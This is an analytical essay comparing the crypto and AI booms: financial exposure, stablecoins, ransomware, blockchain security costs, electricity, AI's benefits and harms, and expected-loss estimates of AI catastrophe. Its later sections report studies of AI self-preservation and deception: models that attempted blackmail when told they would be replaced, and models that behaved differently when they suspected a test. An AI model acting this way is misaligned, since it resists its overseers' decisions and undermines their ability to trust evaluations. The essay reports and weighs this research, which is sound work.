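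Bond market data are broadly consistent with that. The four strongest borrowers pay only slightly more than they did in the summer, and Goldman Sachs expected spreads on all investment-grade American company bonds to peak a little above 93 basis points, compared with more than 600 in 2008. The damage is concentrated among weaker data-centre companies. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default hit a record on 5 November, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

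Spending takes longer to respond, so for now the effect can only be estimated from assumptions. On 4 December the Nasdaq was about 12% below its record. Its companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week when it fell 10%, so a 12% fall amounts to roughly $5 trillion. If Americans own three-quarters of those shares and cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, demand would fall by about $110 billion, or a third of 1% of output. The true effect may be smaller, because many of these shares only fell back to their price at the start of the year.

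There was no sign of job losses in early November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that new figures, released on the day the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, showed that fewer Americans had filed for unemployment benefits. We can infer little about 2027 from these figures, because the effects of the internet bust took a long time to appear.

### Could either boom fail on its own?

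In November 2022, a few days after FTX failed, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz argued in a *Financial Times* article, "Let crypto burn", that crypto financed almost nothing in the real economy, so its collapse would do little harm. They warned that regulating it would make it look respectable, draw in banks and pension funds, and eventually oblige governments to rescue it.

Fabio Panetta, then on the board of the European Central Bank, disagreed. He thought governments could not leave the public unprotected, and wanted them to treat unbacked tokens as gambling. Others worried that links between crypto and banks would form whatever regulators intended, as they had at Silvergate.

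The 2022 crash mostly supports Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's view that isolating crypto protects outsiders. It doesn't support their position on customers, who lost billions to FTX and Celsius. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since regulation is meant to protect customers as well as outsiders.

Governments have since chosen regulation. American regulators admitted Bitcoin funds to stock exchanges and, in 2025, made it easier for banks to hold tokens for customers. America's stablecoin law would rule out a coin like UST, because LUNA, the token that backed it, was not a safe asset. European rules require stablecoin issuers to keep at least 30% of their reserves in banks, or 60% for the largest issuers.

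Stablecoins are safer as a result, but a run would now spread further. If holders redeemed a third of the $300 billion in circulation within days, issuers would have to raise about $100 billion by withdrawing bank deposits and selling short-term government debt. The US market for that debt exceeds $6 trillion and could probably absorb the sales, but a small bank might struggle to replace the deposits.

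Governments can't isolate AI in the same way, because its largest companies are already in most index funds and sell services that other businesses rely on, but they can influence who takes the first losses. Microsoft's shareholders can sell their shares but can't withdraw their money from the company, so a fall in the share price doesn't drain its cash as withdrawals drained Anchor. Goldman Sachs put the five big companies' bond sales at 36% of their 2026 capital spending, so most of the money comes from their own cash and other funding. The data-centre companies with one or two customers are in a position closer to Terra's, because their lenders can't withdraw money overnight but can refuse to renew a loan when it comes due.

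## Benefits and harms beyond the investors

Both technologies affect people who never put money into them. A carmaker can lose weeks of production to criminals who demand payment in Bitcoin, and a graduate can miss out on a job because a company decided to use AI instead. Researchers can measure some effects directly, such as the electricity that miners use. To attribute other effects to a technology, they have to judge what would have happened without it, and most of the serious disputes are about that judgement.

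### Payments and remittances

Blockchain's main promise to people who hadn't invested in it was cheap payments, especially for migrants sending money home. Sending $200 across a border costs about $13 on average, according to the World Bank. Moving the same sum in stablecoins can cost a few cents, though the sender and the recipient may also have to pay to change ordinary money into tokens and back.

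El Salvador ran the biggest test of Bitcoin as everyday money when it made the currency legal tender in 2021 and gave people a free payment app with a $30 bonus. Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households and examined the app's transactions for a 2023 study in *Science*. They found that few people used the app, a small group made most of the transactions, and use was falling. By 2024 only about 1% of the country's remittances came through crypto wallets. In 2025 El Salvador stopped requiring shops to accept Bitcoin, as the International Monetary Fund had asked.

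El Salvador already used the dollar, so its people had little to gain from a new currency. Stablecoins appeal more in countries with high inflation, but the gain from using them for real payments is still modest, about $8 billion a year if they save users 2% on those payments.

### Ransoms and sanctions

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attacks are older than Bitcoin, but crypto let gangs collect large sums from abroad without a bank that could block the payment. Victims paid about $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects the total to reach $900 million as it traces more payments. Only 28% of victims paid, a record low, while gangs claimed 50% more attacks.

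Ransoms transfer money from victims to criminals, so the loss to society comes from the damage the attacks do. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times what all the gangs collected that year. Criminals would surely attempt fewer attacks if they had to take payment some other way, but there is no good estimate of how many fewer, so it is unclear how much of the damage to blame on crypto.

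Sanctions evasion involves far more money. At least $154 billion went to illicit addresses in 2025, up 162% in a year, according to Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026). At least $104 billion of that went to sanctioned organisations, a rise of 694%, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Sanctions Evasion by States Drove Crypto Crime with Nearly 700% YoY Jump* (2026). These percentages imply that payments to sanctioned organisations rose by about $91 billion, and all other illicit payments by only about $4 billion.

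Part of the jump comes from new sanctions, which make payments to a company illicit even if its business hasn't changed. TRM Labs (2026), a competitor of Chainalysis, attributes the largest shift in its own data to new Russia-linked sanctions and better tracing. But *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports that both countries are also turning to crypto, especially stablecoins. The harm is the trade that sanctions would have stopped if crypto weren't available, which is less than $104 billion because some of that money would have moved through shell companies or gold instead.

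The industry's defenders point out that crime makes up less than 1% of crypto activity by Chainalysis' count, as quoted in The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* (2026). TRM Labs puts it at 1.2% of the volume it can attribute. Both percentages look small because most crypto volume is trading. The $154 billion in illicit activity is very large compared with the roughly $390 billion of real payments in stablecoins. This comparison is also rough, since the illicit total covers every kind of token, but it is more relevant to non-investors.

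### The price of doing without banks

Blockchain could still deliver its larger promise of a financial system that needs no trusted institution, but the economist Budish (2024) argues in *Trust at Scale* that securing such a system would cost too much.

Miners compete for a reward, p, on each block. New miners keep joining until their combined costs use up the reward. If N machines each cost c to run for the time it takes to find a block, then

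N × c = p

Someone with more computing power than all the honest miners together can rewrite recent payments. The attacker sells bitcoins for dollars, waits for the dollars, then replaces the blocks that recorded the sale and has the bitcoins back as well. An attacker with A times the honest miners' power who needs t blocks of time spends A × N × c × t. The system is safe only if that is more than V, the value of what the attacker could steal:

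A × N × c × t > V

Putting the two together gives

p > V / (A × t)

In Budish's base case, sellers wait an hour before releasing what they sold, and the attacker spreads the false payments over another hour. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power and takes about 14 blocks, so A × t is 20 and the reward for each block has to be at least 5% of V, the value of the theft. Bitcoin adds about 52,560 blocks a year, so deterring a $1 billion theft would cost users $2.6 trillion a year. Deterring a $40 billion theft would cost as much as the world produces in a year.

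Bitcoin pays its miners far less than that. At $48,000 a coin, the 3.125 new coins in each block are worth $150,000, which on the same assumptions would deter thefts of up to about $3 million. Yet nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin this way, although attackers have hit smaller currencies, including Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic. Budish's explanation is that Bitcoin machines have no other use, so an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would make the attacker's own equipment worthless. This raises the cost of attacking by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

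That protection works only if Bitcoin might collapse, and it doesn't deter anyone who would profit from the collapse, such as a hostile government or a trader betting on a lower price. Longer waits are a cheaper fix. If the waiting and the false payments together took a week, guarding against a $1 billion theft would cost $48 billion a year, but few people want to wait days for a payment to be safe.

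A bank doesn't have this problem, because police and courts protect thousands of banks at once and a credible threat of prison costs little to maintain. Budish's argument applies to blockchains without legal protection, but the most useful tokens have some. A stablecoin's value depends on the company that holds its reserves, and the coin's owner depends on courts to make that company pay. So blockchain's successes so far have mostly come from reintroducing trusted institutions.

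### Electricity

In mining, this security cost takes the form of electricity use. The table uses figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) for data centres and estimates from the University of Cambridge for the blockchains. The percentages are based on world electricity consumption of 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

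| | Yearly electricity use | Share of world use | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, December 2025 | About 190 TWh | 0.7% | 38% in 18 months |
| Ethereum, 2026 | 0.008 TWh | Under 0.0001% | Down more than 99.9% since it gave up mining |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% | 17% in a year |

The Bitcoin estimate is preliminary and relies on a survey of companies that do a little more than half of the mining, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). Miners used more hydropower, so emissions rose by less than electricity use, increasing 20% to about 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 of damage per tonne, those emissions cause about $9 billion of damage a year, mostly to people who own no Bitcoin.

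Little of this supports the payments described above. Most stablecoins run on Ethereum and Tron, which don't use mining. Ethereum's electricity use is down to 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026). Bitcoin's owners could in principle agree to drop mining as Ethereum did, but most have shown no interest.

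Data centres also run email, banking and video, so AI accounts for only part of their electricity use, but that part is growing fastest. Demand from AI-focused centres rose 50% in 2025, according to Enlit World. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA expects all data centres to use 950 TWh by 2030, with AI-focused use tripling. The power needed for each AI task is falling quickly, but the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* explains that more people are using AI and some newer uses take far more energy.

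The first harm that neighbours notice from data centres is higher electricity bills. In the largest American grid region, which serves about 67 million people, yearly auctions pay power stations to be available. The market's independent monitor attributed about $23 billion of extra costs over three of these auctions to data centres. Much of that money is a transfer from households and businesses to the owners of existing power stations, but it still makes people who never asked for a data centre poorer. This partly explains why voters turned against data centres.

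### What AI's users get

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Most pay nothing, so company revenue doesn't reflect most of what they gain. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this gain by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98 a month, which comes to about $97 billion for 82 million users in 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 estimated the gain at $172 billion a year.

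These figures come from survey answers, and people are not very good at predicting what they would miss. Some of one user's gain is also another person's loss. A job applicant may value a chatbot because it writes a better letter than rival applicants can, but that advantage disappears if they all use one. Even after a heavy discount for these problems, the American gain is several times the illustrative $8 billion figure for stablecoins worldwide.

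Some of the strongest medical evidence for AI's benefits comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to screening in which AI helped read the scans. Radiologists in that group had 44% fewer scans to read and found 29% more cancers. In the final results, published in January 2026, the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly.

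AI that reads mammograms recognises patterns in images and doesn't write text. The linguist Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has been a marketing device since researchers coined it for a grant proposal in the 1950s, and that putting protein models, chess programs and chatbots under one name is part of the sales pitch. This is a fair warning about evidence, because a good result in a mammogram trial doesn't show that a chatbot gives safe medical advice. But it would be wrong to conclude that the systems have nothing in common. Many of them use neural networks, similar training methods and the same chips, so investment in one tends to help the others.

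AI may well find drug candidates faster, but clinical trials still take years, so a medical discovery also does less good at first than its headline suggests.

### Harms that people attribute to AI

Jobs that companies never advertise are hard to count because their loss doesn't show up as layoffs. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for evidence of this loss in American payroll records. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady.

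Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark and found almost no effect on pay or hours. They could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab saw no unusual change in the American mix of occupations by late 2025. The three findings can all be true if the effect falls on a small group of beginners. In the same years, interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after their pandemic hiring, and either could have hurt those beginners. None of the studies covers the months of 2026 when companies' spending on AI grew fastest.

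If software does the same work for less, customers or shareholders gain what the worker loses, and the worker is free to do something else, so a lost wage isn't automatically a loss to society. Society does lose the time people spend out of work and the skills they never learn. Those losses can be very large if unemployment lasts for years or affects a tenth of the workforce at once.

Harm to chatbot users is similarly hard to attribute. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, which at 800 million users is about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress. Some families have sued AI companies over relatives' deaths, citing particular conversations, which are more direct evidence about individual cases. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, researchers at OpenAI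 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that heavier users were lonelier. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work and a small number of the attacks succeeding. Anthropic, which sells security tools, was the only source for the details. A wider measure, the number of attacks claimed by ransomware gangs, rose 6% from a year earlier to 4,641 in the first half of 2026, according to the security company Bitdefender's count, reported in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). If AI had made break-ins much easier for ordinary criminals, that number should have risen faster, unless defenders were improving at the same pace.

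Armies already use AI to choose targets, and the people who may be targeted have no say in how much the armies trust it. An American officer said in 2024 that the Pentagon's Maven system had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. The same year the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that reviewers sometimes spent 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking.

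### When promises fail and when they come true

A technology can do damage by disappointing its investors or by working as they hoped. The table lists the main harm in each case.

| | If the promises fail | If the promises come true |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | Token holders lose money, and the mining power was wasted | Security costs climb, governments lose some control over payments, and runs on tokens reach more banks |
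| AI | Investors, pension savers and lenders lose far more, and some of the $1.4 trillion build-out was wasted | Users gain enormously, but many workers may lose their living, attackers become more capable, and people could lose control of the systems |

If blockchain fails, people who didn't invest in it are fairly safe, as the 2022 crash showed. Budish's argument makes it unlikely that blockchain will fully succeed. AI could cause large harms whether it fails or succeeds, and some of the worst would come from the success its promoters are aiming for.

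AI will probably keep some of its promises and break others. A system that performs too poorly to satisfy investors can still be good enough for a scammer, or for an officer who has only 20 seconds to make a decision. AI could also quite possibly replace most office work but never earn back the cost of the data centres, if competition drives the price of that work close to zero.

### Adding up the expected loss

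When several losses L are possible, each with its own probability p, their expected losses add up:

E = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Every number in the next table is invented, to show how the sum behaves.

| Invented outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token crash | 60% | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| Stablecoin run that hurts banks | 5% | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
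| AI investment bust | 40% | $2 trillion | $800 billion |
| Mass displacement of workers | 10% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Loss of human control over AI | 0.5% | $1,000 trillion | $5 trillion |

The two blockchain rows add up to $110 billion and the three AI rows to $6.8 trillion. The least likely outcome accounts for nearly three-quarters of the AI total, but its share would be 22% if its probability were 0.05%, and 97% if its probability were 5%. Any such sum therefore depends mostly on one probability that nobody can observe.

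Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, within 100 years, the median respondent said 5% and the mean was 14.4%. An expected loss depends on the mean, which a minority of very worried people can pull up. The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another group about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. That event is narrower than AI causing the outcome in any way, so its probability ought to be lower.

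In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions, put it at 0.38%. With the invented $1,000 trillion loss, that row would be $30 trillion using the experts' figure and $3.8 trillion using the superforecasters'. Neither group has a record on this kind of question, but both have one on AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Underestimating AI's progress in mathematics doesn't prove either group wrong about extinction, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the lowest estimate.

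The size of the loss is also open to dispute. The $1,000 trillion is more than eight years of world output. Counting people who haven't been born yet could make it thousands of times larger, and then even a tiny probability of it would outweigh everything else. Philosophers call the extreme version of this reasoning Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. If the reward is big enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however unlikely the story is. Almost everyone thinks this reasoning is wrong, but they disagree about why. One problem is that the stranger can always raise the reward without producing any evidence.

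The sum above is also lopsided because it contains only losses. A fair sum would include the possibility that AI prevents a pandemic. However, leaving out the last row because its probability is unknown treats that probability as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. A government considering a particular rule needs to know how far it would lower the probability, and there is even less evidence on that.

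### Are the warnings advertising?

In September 2026, safety came to dominate the public debate about AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, attributes this to a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha thinks that utopian promises and panic about rogue machines are both bad metaphors that misdirect public concern and the law.

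Other critics see a motive behind warnings about AI. Vinsel's idea of criti-hype implies that a warning can advertise a product's power. When the warning comes from AI companies, politicians may also conclude that only a few careful companies should be allowed to build AI, which would benefit the existing ones. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that technology investors make reducing existential risk part of their pitch, so that a reckless bet looks like a moral duty. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) had already sorted the people in the debate into factions, some motivated by potential revenue and some by national security, and warned lawmakers to notice the subtext.

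Only some of the people who give warnings have this motive. Coxon gave up a job at one of the companies that profit from the boom. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing valuable shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. The warnings also look like clumsy advertising, since executives gave investors a reason to sell chip shares when they called for a slowdown in September.

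Safety researchers prefer to argue from tests. "We're catching our AIs lying," Kokotajlo told an interviewer, as quoted in Prospect. In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies a fictional office job with access to email. The models read that an executive planned to replace them and was hiding an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. In a version where Claude had to state whether it thought the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 7% of those where it said it was being tested.

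A few months later OpenAI and the testing firm Apollo Research trained a model to stop hiding its actions. The rate of covert behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this accounted for some of the improvement. This makes the results less informative, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

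Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared such work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into them. The criticism does apply to the blackmail scenario, because its designers left the models few other ways to reach their goal. The scenario shows what a model can do under those conditions, but the 96% rate doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The models are also more than a year old, and the tests don't support any predicted date for human extinction. Still, anyone can criticise and repeat the tests, so their value as evidence doesn't depend on who profits from them.

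### Two inferences, and a third position

If AI is overhyped, as crypto was, the dangers that depend on the inflated claims are overstated. For example, an AI that never becomes able to run a company by itself is less likely to escape human control. But hype worsens the dangers that come from trusting a system too much, so people who conclude from the hype that AI's dangers are overstated are only partly right. Crypto is also a poor guide to AI's dangers, because outsiders were mostly safe when crypto's promises failed, and its critics never had to worry much about what would happen if those promises came true.

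Doubts about hype matter even if the dangers of AI are vast. The probability in the last row of the table depends on how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, and hype distorts judgments of both. Hype also changes the danger itself. It brings in money that speeds up development, and a company with a revenue target has a reason to cut its testing short.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, chart responses to AI by how seriously they take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years score high only on potential, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics. People who want to protect existing professions and rules score high only on obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously. They expect AI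 to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change.

Their evidence is partly about what AI still does badly. AI has advanced fast on tasks with checkable answers, but when they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is wise because such results go out of date quickly. They were also announcing a new research organisation built on this view, which gives them a reason to promote it.

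The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't an argument against the essay. A better objection is that the obstacles don't slow all uses equally. A hospital needs approval before it uses a new AI system and a criminal doesn't, so the harms may well spread faster than the benefits.

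Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand a shock and recover, which they call the most neglected defence. Building it doesn't require first settling the probability of catastrophe. Ransomware is a small example. Companies have become better at responding to attacks, which is one reason fewer of them pay. But gangs reacted by targeting larger victims, and the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 in a year.
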